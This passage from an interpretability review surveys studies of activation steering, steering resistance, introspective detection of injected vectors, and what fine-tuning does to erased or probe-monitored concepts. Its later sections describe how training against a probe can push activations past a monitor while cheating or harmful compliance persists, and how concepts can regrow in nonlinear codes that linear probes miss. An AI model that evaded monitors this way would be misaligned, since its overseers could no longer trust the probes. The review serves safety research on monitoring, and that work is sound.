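The size of the correction could explain why a single cap sometimes fails. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the final token's activation at one layer with its value from the correctly ordered prompt. In the Qwen model they tested, this produced 1.4% of the gain from making the same replacement at that layer and all later ones. In Llama, the effect was slightly negative, at −1.5%.

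That contrast is weaker evidence for intervening at many layers than it appears. Replacing the final token's activation at every later layer also replaces it at the last layer, which determines the answer, so the model is bound to answer as it would to the correct prompt. The experiment does show that a single replacement at an early layer, 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama, has almost no effect.

Steering at those layers did work when the vector was large enough. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They lost nearly all their effect when they were scaled down to the length of that difference. A cap's corrections are also of a natural size, since it only restores a projection to a value that is common in ordinary answers. A lone cap could therefore be weak even if no later layer counteracted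 it.

Shih and colleagues also added a steering vector and subtracted it again at a later layer. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed its task-specific effect. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, where unrelated vectors of the same size had also begun to influence the answer. The steering therefore seems to depend on the vector remaining in the residual stream for many layers, and it could not remain there if the next few layers always erased it.

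### Removing a direction at every layer

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues capped. He gave it 100 requests whose framing conflicted mildly with its values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of the text. He then computed the difference between the average layer 40 activations for those 42 requests and for the other 58, measured just before the first word of the answer.

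Steering at layer 40 alone was enough to control how often the model asked clarifying questions, and the 39 later layers did not undo the effect. On 50 test requests, the model asked clarifying questions 40% of the time without steering, 0% with a negative push of size 12, and 86% with a positive push of the same size. A push of 12 is about as large as the typical length of the whole residual stream at that layer. A push of 3 lowered the rate to 16% in the negative direction and raised it to 50% in the positive direction.

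Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction by removing it from the residual stream at all 80 layers. Following the 2024 work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, he reasoned that later layers could rewrite the direction if he removed it at only one. He computed the direction from half the requests and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in the first test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the second. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

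He did not try ablating only one layer, so the experiment does not show whether rewriting would have occurred in that case. Some clarifying questions remained, which shows that preventing rewriting is not enough to remove the behaviour. In the first test, two of the nine were on requests that the model had previously answered directly.

Imprecision in the estimated direction could account for part of the remainder. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. If both are estimates of one true direction, with independent errors of equal size, each has a cosine of about 0.91 with the true direction, because 0.91² is roughly 0.82. As with the refusal directions, ablation removes a fraction of the signal equal to the square of that cosine, so about 18% of a signal along the true direction would survive. The remainder could be larger at layers far from layer 40 if the true direction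 changes with depth. Whether the model asks a question may also depend partly on information that this direction doesn't carry.

### Restoration of corrupted inputs

Models can recover from damage to their input as well as to their activations. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged questions by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They examined how five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters still answered many of these questions correctly. They also trained two small transformers without feed-forward layers on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. These models could often continue a sequence after the researchers corrupted some of its numbers, though their training had not required this.

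Garg and Beck looked for where the recovery happens by running a model on the corrupted input and replacing activations at chosen positions with those from the clean input. In the larger of the two small models, which had 10 layers, replacing the activation at a corrupted position in the first layer changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing one at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at intact positions had the larger effect, and near the output almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift. Switching off half or all of the attention heads in any one layer of the small model left accuracy nearly unchanged on average, so the recovery did not depend on a particular layer's heads.

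Garg and Beck describe this as related to self-repair after ablation but distinct from it. The finding is weak evidence that later layers would rewrite a capped projection, because corruption leaves some words intact and the model can draw on them. Lu and colleagues capped every token, so the model had no uncapped positions to draw on. But the cap did not change the part of the residual stream perpendicular to the axis. If later layers used that part to restore what the prompt implied, then in a jailbreak they would restore the harmful role.

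The size of the disturbance also mattered. Garg and Beck moved activations in steps from their clean to their corrupted values and compared the change in output with a linear prediction. At a quarter of the distance, the prediction was accurate for every group of examples. At the full distance, the prediction errors in the language models' final layers were six to eight times as large when the model had failed to recover as when it had succeeded. Rulli and colleagues found that only extreme targets had a lasting effect. If capping behaves similarly, its small corrections would be relatively easy for a model to undo.

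## Recovery from steering while an answer is being written

The effect of steering can persist through every layer of the forward pass and still fade as the answer gets longer, because each new token also depends on the text already written. If steering pushes the first sentences off topic, they no longer fit the user's question, which can make the model likely to write a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" next. After that phrase, an on-topic sentence is more likely than it was at the start, even though the size of the steering vector hasn't changed.

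A long answer also gives an unlikely restart many chances to occur. Suppose a steered model has a 1% chance of starting over at each sentence. Over ten sentences, the chance of at least one restart is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A restart then stays in the context and influences everything that follows.

### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

McKenzie and colleagues measured endogenous steering resistance in five chat models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and used vectors from sparse autoencoders at one layer to steer each answer towards an unrelated concept. For each vector, they looked for the strength at which a model's first attempts would average 30 out of 100. Another model scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the answer explicitly started over.

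In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with methods that involved standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an ordinary explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics, so the steering still had some effect.

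Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of these restarts improved the answer, so the model successfully recovered in 3.8% of steered responses. Each of the other four models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. The 70B model was the largest of the five, but the models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison does not show that size is the cause.

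Recovery does not depend on sparse autoencoders. When the researchers made steering vectors from random Wikipedia articles instead, Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses. But they chose to steer at layer 33 of 80 partly because recovery was easier to interpret there, so these rates may be higher than at other layers.

Recovery also requires moderate steering strength, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering reduces the answer to repetition. In a separate test that used the same strength for every concept, successful recovery peaked at only 1.0%, because any one strength is too weak for some concepts and too strong for others.

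### What changes the recovery rate

McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in recovery by comparing answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26. Ablating these features during steering lowered the rate of successful recovery by about a quarter, from 3.8% to 2.8%, and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Ablating random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, so the drop was specific to the chosen features. On 20 new questions, ablating the chosen features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop from only about 12 responses to 9.

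Eighteen of these 26 features were at least slightly more active when the text was off topic, as one would expect if they detected off-topic text. The other eight were more active when it was on topic, so it is unclear whether the set as a whole detects off-topic text. Ablating either group alone also reduced recovery.

Prompting the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B started over in 31.7% of responses and recovered successfully in 14.8%. About half of the restarts still helped, so the instruction made restarts more common but no more effective.

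Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the restarts did not succeed more often. The training did not include steering, so the experiment does not show whether a model could learn to overcome it.

### What triggers a restart

A restart could mean that the model detects the added vector, or only that it reads its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B as the beginning of its own answer. It started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In steered runs on the same questions, it started over in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts helped. (This rate is below the earlier 7.4% because the comparison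 left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early.)

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model does not detect the steering vector internally. Steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. Internal detection of the vector might still contribute to restarts in the steered model, but the restarts are not evidence that it does.

That leaves the question of how the model stays on topic after a restart while the vector is still pushing it away. The researchers took 447 episodes of recovery and compared the relevance of what the model wrote under steering in three situations:

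| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 8.7 |
| The question and an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic attempt and restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the text after the restart, raised the score by about 22 points. The natural recovery raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the later resistance.

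McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. An explicit correction in the context may affect the model more strongly than an ordinary on-topic passage. The act of correcting may also activate other mechanisms in the model, or the model may use the disturbance to identify what to suppress.

Selection could also explain some of the difference. The researchers count an episode as recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The third row therefore seems to contain only text that had already turned out well, while the other two contain new continuations, both good and bad. If so, the test understates how much ordinary context explains, and the case for a separate internal mechanism is weaker than it appears from the scores.

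### How far the results extend to safety steering

The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that drift back to the topic without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure but abandoned it because it indicated recovery where a human reader saw little. They added vectors at only one layer and did not test steering meant to make a model safer or more honest.

All the concepts were harmless, and the researchers favoured concrete ones, such as body positions, because models are poor at recognising abstract steering as abnormal. A direction for assistant-like character is closer to one of their abstract examples, that the assistant should reject a request diplomatically. Steering along this direction can also change an answer's tone or how readily the model helps while keeping the answer on topic, so the text may contain no obvious mistake to correct. Explicit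 restarts may therefore be rarer under character steering than the 3.8% measured here.

### When the text preserves the effect of steering

Earlier text can also prolong the effect of steering. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, including safety, politeness and answer formatting, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, after they steered a single token towards refusal, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

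Steering can affect later tokens in two ways. The model can respond to the words already written, or its attention can draw on the altered activations of the steered tokens, which are stored during generation. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not separate these two effects.

*VERS* (2026) provides some evidence on the second route. It steered a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 3% to 5% of tokens, and found that the effect did not fade over long answers. It then ran the same 789 finished answers through the model with and without steering, and found that the stored activations from the steered tokens had very little influence on later tokens. In this case, the effect seems to have lasted because the steering was repeated and had already changed the text.

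Steered answers do not usually recover. A model that starts by refusing is more likely to keep refusing, just as one that admits a mistake is more likely to correct it.

### Written reasoning as a second carrier

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives earlier text even more influence. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses. They shifted the model's activations away from refusal and found that its original written reasoning helped it keep refusing. The model still refused 61% of the requests when that reasoning was left in place, but only 30% when it was removed.

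That protection depended on the model writing its reasoning before the shift. When the model wrote new reasoning under the shift, its refusals mostly disappeared. The new reasoning still reduced refusals, though by less, after the researchers stopped changing the activations.

The result looks more like redundancy than repair. Yang and colleagues describe the original reasoning as actively counteracting the intervention, but that reasoning is fixed text and cannot change in response. The decision to refuse is present in both the activations and the written reasoning, like the two copies of y in the earlier example h = (y, y).

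The same redundancy could weaken a defence that starts correcting the model only at the final answer. If the model has already adopted a harmful role in its reasoning, that reasoning stays in the context. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the experiments did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered.

Steering can change a model's answer to a wrong one even when the model writes out its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the model invents false facts to support the new answer from cases in which its reasoning is correct but its final answer does not follow from it.

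### Models that detect steering

Some models can detect steering internally, although restarts do not require this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested detection by telling models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asking whether they detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection immediately, before it had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it.

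*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how Gemma 3 27B detects vectors injected into its activations. At one injection strength, the model reported 10.8% of injections, with no false positives. The paper traces these reports to two groups of features. The later group makes the model answer "no" by default. The earlier group responds to many different injected vectors and suppresses the later group, so the model can answer "yes".

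When the researchers ablated the refusal direction, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would hide some of their detection ability. This ability was absent before chat training and strongest when the model answered as the assistant.

An injected vector might also just make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small models. Injection raised the score of "yes" by almost the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about a fact where the right answer was no. This bias would appear only when there is an injection, so a lack of false alarms in unsteered runs does not rule it out.

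The Gemma study has better evidence against the idea that the reports come only from a push along a single "yes" direction. The researchers steered along the difference between two easily detected concepts, first in one direction and then in the opposite one, and repeated this for many pairs. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. If the idea were right, at most one direction in each pair could have done so.

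Even when a model detects an injected concept, it may not identify or report it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally answered that nothing had been injected, although its activations contained clear signs of an injection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

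### Detection without resistance

A model that can report steering might still be unable to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this by training seven models to report injected vectors and name their concepts. On concepts absent from the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, up from 7.9% before training.

All five models that were steered towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions gave the targeted answer more often after detection training than before. The increases ranged from 4 to 25 percentage points, and the largest was in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%.

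This does not necessarily mean that the original models resisted better, because under strong steering they often wrote incoherent text, which did not count as the targeted answer. At the highest strength, 55% of responses from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent but tended to give the wrong answer.

The researchers also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with harmful requests. With steering, the detection-trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original. But even without steering, it complied with 23% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original. Detection training had damaged the model's refusals, so much of the difference may not be a response to steering.

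Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report does not feed into anything that cancels the vector's effect on the answer. Their training rewarded models for reporting an injection, not for answering correctly in spite of one. The results therefore show that detection does not automatically bring resistance, but leave open whether models could learn to resist. Detection in Gemma 2 9B also failed for almost all vectors with directions very different from those used in training.

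### Tampering and defence

McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but could equally weaken a safety method that steers it, because the model cannot distinguish the two. If models become much better at recovering, developers would probably lose more than attackers. An attacker who can add vectors to the residual stream can probably also change their strength, alter the text or delete an instruction to self-monitor. A developer has to keep ordinary answers coherent, which limits a defence to moderate strengths, where recovery is most likely.

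A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that steering could stop working before long, as the gap closes between steering that is too weak to last and steering that ruins the answer. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, was an owl. The smaller models did so at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test used a simple kind of vector and only a few questions. The author suspects the result is mostly due to larger models storing facts more redundantly, which would make false facts unusually hard to induce.

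Explicit recovery is currently a small obstacle to both attacks and defences that use steering. Even when Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to monitor itself, about 85% of its steered responses contained no successful restart. The text already in the conversation may matter more for a defence such as activation capping. If the cap is on from the first token, each assistant-like sentence makes the next one more likely. If it starts after several turns in a harmful role, those turns remain in the context and keep pushing the model toward that role. A developer could measure the difference by starting the same cap at the first turn in one set of conversations and at the tenth in another.

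## What further training does to a constrained concept

During a forward pass, a model can compensate for an intervention only with the components it already has. Further training removes this limit by changing the weights. If an intervention removes information that the task needs, the error rises, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower it. Some of these adjustments write the information along directions that did not carry it before. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire derive how this regrowth begins and test how well probes can read a concept afterwards.

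### Regrowth under a fixed projection

Their simplest model is linear and has two layers. Its input x contains core features, which the model should use, and one unwanted feature u. An encoder W produces the activation Wx, and an output vector w turns it into a prediction. Once the model has learned to use u, the researchers insert a projection P that removes the direction v along which the encoder writes u. This is directional ablation, and the prediction becomes

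ŷ = w·(PWx).

Training then continues with P fixed.

Let W_u be the vector that the encoder adds to the activation for each unit of u. A small change e in this vector changes the prediction by u(Pw·e). If δ is the slope of the error with respect to the prediction, and E denotes an average over examples, the average error changes by E(δu)(Pw·e). Gradient descent moves against this slope, so W_u changes at the rate

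−E(δu) Pw.

The projection P removes the component of w along v, so the old encoding of u along v gets no gradient and does not change. The new encoding grows along Pw, the part of the output vector that remains after the projection. The output already reads the core features along this direction.

Regrowth starts at its full rate as soon as the projection P is inserted. In a well-trained model, the errors δ are uncorrelated with u, so E(δu) is zero before the projection. Inserting P removes the term βu from the prediction, where β is the weight the model gave to u. If the loss is half the squared error, and u has variance 1 and is independent of the core features, E(δu) jumps to −β. The regrowth rate is then βPw, which doesn't depend on how much of u the remaining directions already encode.

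Suppose the encoder writes a core feature c along (1, 0) and u along (0, 1), and w = (2, 1), so the prediction is 2c + u. Removing the second coordinate leaves Pw = (2, 0) and the prediction 2c. One training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × (2, 0) = (0.2, 0) to u's encoding, which becomes (0.2, 1). The projection still removes the 1, but the 0.2 remains and is multiplied by the output weight of 2, so the prediction becomes 2c + 0.4u. This single step restores 40% of the model's original dependence on u, but the projection on v measured after the intervention is still zero.

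The two features now share a coordinate, so a second ablation does more harm than the first. Suppose training continues with the other weights fixed until u's encoding is (0.5, 1), which restores the original prediction. If a developer then removes this new direction instead of the old one, c's encoding changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4), and the output's weight on c drops from 2 to 1.2. With longer training, the output vector also changes, and the two features slowly separate again.

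How long training continues also matters, especially if the core features partly predict u. The model can then recover quickly by relying more on those features, and it shifts weight back to u only later. Fel and colleagues work through a simplified case in which the core features explain 90% of u's variance. Stopping at the best moment leaves the model with 53% of its original dependence on u and only 2% of the extra error that the projection caused. When the core features do not predict u, stopping early has no such advantage.

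The researchers saw re-encoding in a real network too. They trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell landbirds from waterbirds using pictures in which every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water. To stop the model from relying on the background, they penalised the output's dependence on a background direction. When they kept that direction fixed, the model's encoding of the background moved away from it. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this movement, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. With updates only every 5,000 steps, the dependence could return between them.

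### Regrowth in a residual network

In a transformer, many layers come before an intervention, and all of them can take part in the regrowth. Let block i add f_i to the residual stream, let the projection act after block j, and let F be everything after it. The gradient that reaches the output of block i is

δ (∂r_j/∂r_i)ᵀ P∇F,

where r_i is the stream after block i and ∇F is the slope of the prediction with respect to the projected stream. Because each block adds to the stream instead of replacing it, ∂r_j/∂r_i always contains the identity matrix. Every earlier block therefore gets the signal P∇F directly, along with whatever passes through the blocks in between. Each block that has access to u is pushed to write it along directions that the later layers already read.

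In the forward-pass experiments, compensation came from components after the ablated one. Training can also change the layers before the intervention, so a search limited to later layers could miss compensation in the earlier ones.

The only part of a residual network that this process cannot change is the part of the output matrix of the last block before the projection that writes along v. Earlier blocks can still write u along v, because a later block may read it there and copy it to another direction before the projection. Blocks after the projection can write along v again, and attention can bring u in from another token.

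Activation capping would create similar pressure if a developer kept the cap on during fine-tuning. Wherever the cap acts, it sets the projection to the threshold τ regardless of what earlier layers wrote, so those layers get no gradient along the axis. If part of what the cap removed was useful for the fine-tuning task, the earlier layers would get a gradient to supply it along other directions. A cap added only after training creates no such pressure. These predictions follow from the capping formula, and Fel and colleagues did not test capping.

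### When refitting leads to a nonlinear code

Since the regrown encoding is linear, a refitted probe can find it, and a developer could recompute the projection at regular intervals. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one nonlinear block before the projection and one after it. The network had to predict a yes-or-no label from six core features and u. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with u and 0.652 without it.

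Refitting the projection every 20 steps or less often gave the network time to rebuild a linear encoding before each refit. A linear probe could then explain 90% to 93% of the variance in u. A fresh erasure lowered accuracy to about 0.50, no better than guessing and well below what the core features alone could provide, because it also removed part of those features' encoding.

With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the model still used u, but in a form that the linear probe could not detect and the linear erasure could not remove. The linear probe's R² never exceeded 0.014, while a small neural network trained as a probe reached 0.99. Accuracy just after a fresh erasure was 0.80, almost the best possible with u.

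This form is approximately a product of u and a core feature. A single neuron shows where it comes from. Suppose the neuron outputs c + u when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, with c equal to 3 or −3 and u equal to 1 or −1:

| | Output if u = 1 | Output if u = −1 | Difference | Difference after linear erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| c = −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

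Linear erasure removes the average difference of 1. The remaining activation depends on u in opposite directions for the two values of c, so a linear probe, which needs a consistent difference, cannot detect u. A later nonlinear layer with access to c can recover u by reversing the sign when c is negative.

The information needed for this code is present before any refitting. Even in an untrained network, a nonlinear probe recovered u after linear erasure with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. Refitting strengthens the code and trains the later block to use it. This takes longer than regrowing the linear encoding because no later component decodes the code properly at first, so there is little gradient to improve it. Frequent refits keep erasing the faster linear encoding, and the slower one eventually replaces it.

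The main run used one random seed, and the refit interval at which the nonlinear code takes over is not fixed. In a second set of runs, with five seeds and somewhat different numbers, refitting every 20 steps also led to the nonlinear code, after several hundred steps of linear regrowth. The linear probe then had an R² of 0.12 to 0.27, and the nonlinear probe had 0.95 to 0.96.

The code is useful only if a nonlinear layer follows it. When the researchers removed the later block, accuracy fell to 0.50 even though a nonlinear probe could still read u with an R² of 0.93. In a language model, almost every layer has nonlinear layers after it, so this condition offers little protection.

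Behaviour can reveal the code without a nonlinear probe. If accuracy just after a fresh erasure is higher than the best achievable without the concept, the model must still be using the concept. Fel and colleagues could calculate that limit for the small network, but a developer would rarely know it for a concept such as refusal or character.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still monitorable therefore depends on which monitor one has in mind. Fel and colleagues define five levels, each of which allows more of the original monitor to change:

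| Level | Monitor | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe | Nothing |
| L2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer | The direction |
| L3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| L4 | A probe at another layer of the same model | The layer as well |
| L5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Everything |

If L1 fails and L2 succeeds, training has moved the concept to another linear direction. If L2 fails and L3 succeeds, the concept has a nonlinear encoding at that layer. L4 can succeed where L2 fails because a later layer has turned a nonlinear encoding back into a linear one. L5 can detect harmful text, but it doesn't show whether the trained model still represents harmfulness internally.

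The bird experiment is an example of the nonlinear case. At layer 9 of DINOv2, the researchers applied LEACE, which makes the average activations for the two backgrounds equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance. The original direction scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

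Failure at several levels can also mean that the concept really has faded. One penalty in the bird experiment multiplied the output's sensitivity to the background direction by the activation's projection onto that direction. Training can shrink this product by making the output less sensitive to the background or by making the encoder stop representing it. With this penalty at DINOv2's last layer, the scores of newly fitted linear and nonlinear probes both fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe scored at most 0.02 higher than the linear one, so much of the information had probably been lost.

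### Attached and detached gradients

Developers can also use a probe's score as a training signal to teach the model to avoid what the probe detects. Suppose a model cheats in half of its answers, and the probe scores cheating at 2 and honest work at 0, for an average of 1. Training could lower the average to 0.2 by reducing cheating to 10% of answers. It could also lower the average to 0.2 by changing the model's activations so that cheating scores only 0.4, while the model still cheats half the time.

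If s is the score of an answer and p its probability, the gradient of the average score has one term for each route:

E(s ∇log p) + E(∇s).

The first term changes which answers the model gives, while the second changes the activations behind an answer that stays the same. Training uses both terms when the gradient is attached. When it is detached, training treats each answer's score as a constant and uses only the first term. The activations still change as the weights do, but training doesn't directly reward the model for lowering the score of the same text.

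Fel and colleagues compared attached and detached gradients on a file-peeking task with Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated peeking with either type of gradient, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. On chess puzzles, the original model looked up a forbidden answer file 30% of the time, while none of the models trained with the probe penalty did so more than 0.4% of the time. Even training with the attached gradient therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as the probe's score.

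The two methods affected the probe very differently. To measure this, the researchers ran each trained model over the same transcripts from the original model, so any change came from the activations, not the text. For harmfulness, they ran a similar comparison on Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose refusals had already been removed.

| Task and measure | Original probe before training | After attached training | After detached training | Refitted probe after attached training |
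|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-peeking, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness after 50 updates, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness after 400 updates, Mistral only, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two classes, so 0.57 is barely better than guessing. The AUROC of 0.30 is worse than chance, because the probe ranked a harmful answer below a safe one 70% of the time. In every case, a new linear probe recovered most or all of the lost performance.

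A further experiment links the damage to gradients sent through the scored activations. Fel and colleagues began with a training method that penalised harmful output without sending such gradients, then added only a penalty from the original probe with these gradients attached. This lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. These harmfulness results come from one seed per setting, whereas the file-peeking results average three seeds.

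Moving the old monitor to another layer would not have solved the problem. The attached penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. This is expected from the derivation for residual networks, since the gradient passes through all the earlier layers.

### Updating the probe during training

The harmfulness comparison builds on a method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026). The method uses an attached gradient and penalises each token until the probe places it clearly on the harmless side. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

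With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had circumvented the probe by moving the activations across its boundary without removing the behaviour.

Updating the probe after every training step prevented this and reduced harmful answers, but the models rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were disrupted text. The same method worked better for honesty in Qwen3-14B. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and the answers stayed coherent.

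Libon and colleagues conclude that developers can still monitor a model after using the method, because new linear probes scored 0.85 to 0.90 on harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 on dishonesty, close to the scores before training. That conclusion is about L2, and the table shows that L1 fails under the same kind of training, even when the probe in the penalty is refitted after every update. Which result matters depends on whether the developer refits the monitor before using it again.

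These experiments also limit how far the product code result generalizes. In the small network, frequent refitting drove the unwanted feature into a nonlinear encoding. In the harmfulness runs, a nonlinear probe beat a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same margin as in a model trained without any penalty on harm. One possible reason is that the small network needed u to predict the label, so training strongly favored finding another way to use it. Training that rewards a language model only for avoiding harmful answers puts less pressure on it to preserve harmfulness in a hidden form. Another is that a penalty leaves the linear encoding available to later layers, whereas a projection blocks it completely. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

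### Sycophancy and frozen readers

Training against a concept can leave the original probe almost intact. Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. Training this model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses makes it more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user pressures it. They penalised the training objective's dependence on a sycophancy direction at layer 17. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model still gained the other abilities the training provides.

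The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe separated the test replies perfectly. The test was fairly easy because the replies came from ten templates that openly stated agreement or disagreement, for example by apologizing for a mistake. The concept remained linearly readable even though the penalty direction was recomputed every 10 steps. This is another case where frequent refitting did not produce the result seen in the small network.

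The weight changes that reduced sycophancy were concentrated just before the penalised layer, as the derivation suggests. When the researchers copied the weights of five neighbouring layers, ending at or just after layer 17, from the penalised model into one with ordinary training, they reproduced about three-quarters of the reduction. Copying single layers from after that point reproduced none of it.

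A frozen copy of the original model can keep the scoring probe valid. The copy processes the trained model's output, and the probe scores the copy's activations, which training can't change. This method lowered the average harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both models. It also made them refuse 14% to 20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 2% to 10% for the attached method.

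With longer training, the optimisation changed the text the models produced. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the original probe still worked well, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and measured harmfulness was still 0.01. But the answers had become long moralising passages or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe requests. Optimising against a probe's score can therefore produce bad behaviour even when the probe still works.

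The largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues report the reduction in sycophancy for that model, but not how well probes survived. They leave open whether their mostly favourable monitoring results extend to the largest models and to full-length training runs. Training length could matter as much as model size, since the product code develops slowly and the original harmfulness probe was much worse after 400 updates than after 50. Fel and colleagues also don't claim to have found every form of circumvention. For example, a model might spread a concept across several layers or tokens, and a probe that reads one layer at one token could miss it.

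### Fine-tuning that does not involve the probe

Most fine-tuning doesn't involve a monitor, so no gradient specifically pushes activations across the monitor's boundary. The monitor may still fail because the representation changes for other reasons. In the most direct test of this, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

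Fine-tuning rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's samples, 38 directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

A rotation of this size need not do much damage. If a direction turns by 35 degrees, its projection on the old direction is still cos 35°, or 82%, of its length. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's samples, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82% to 86% that rotation alone would have left.

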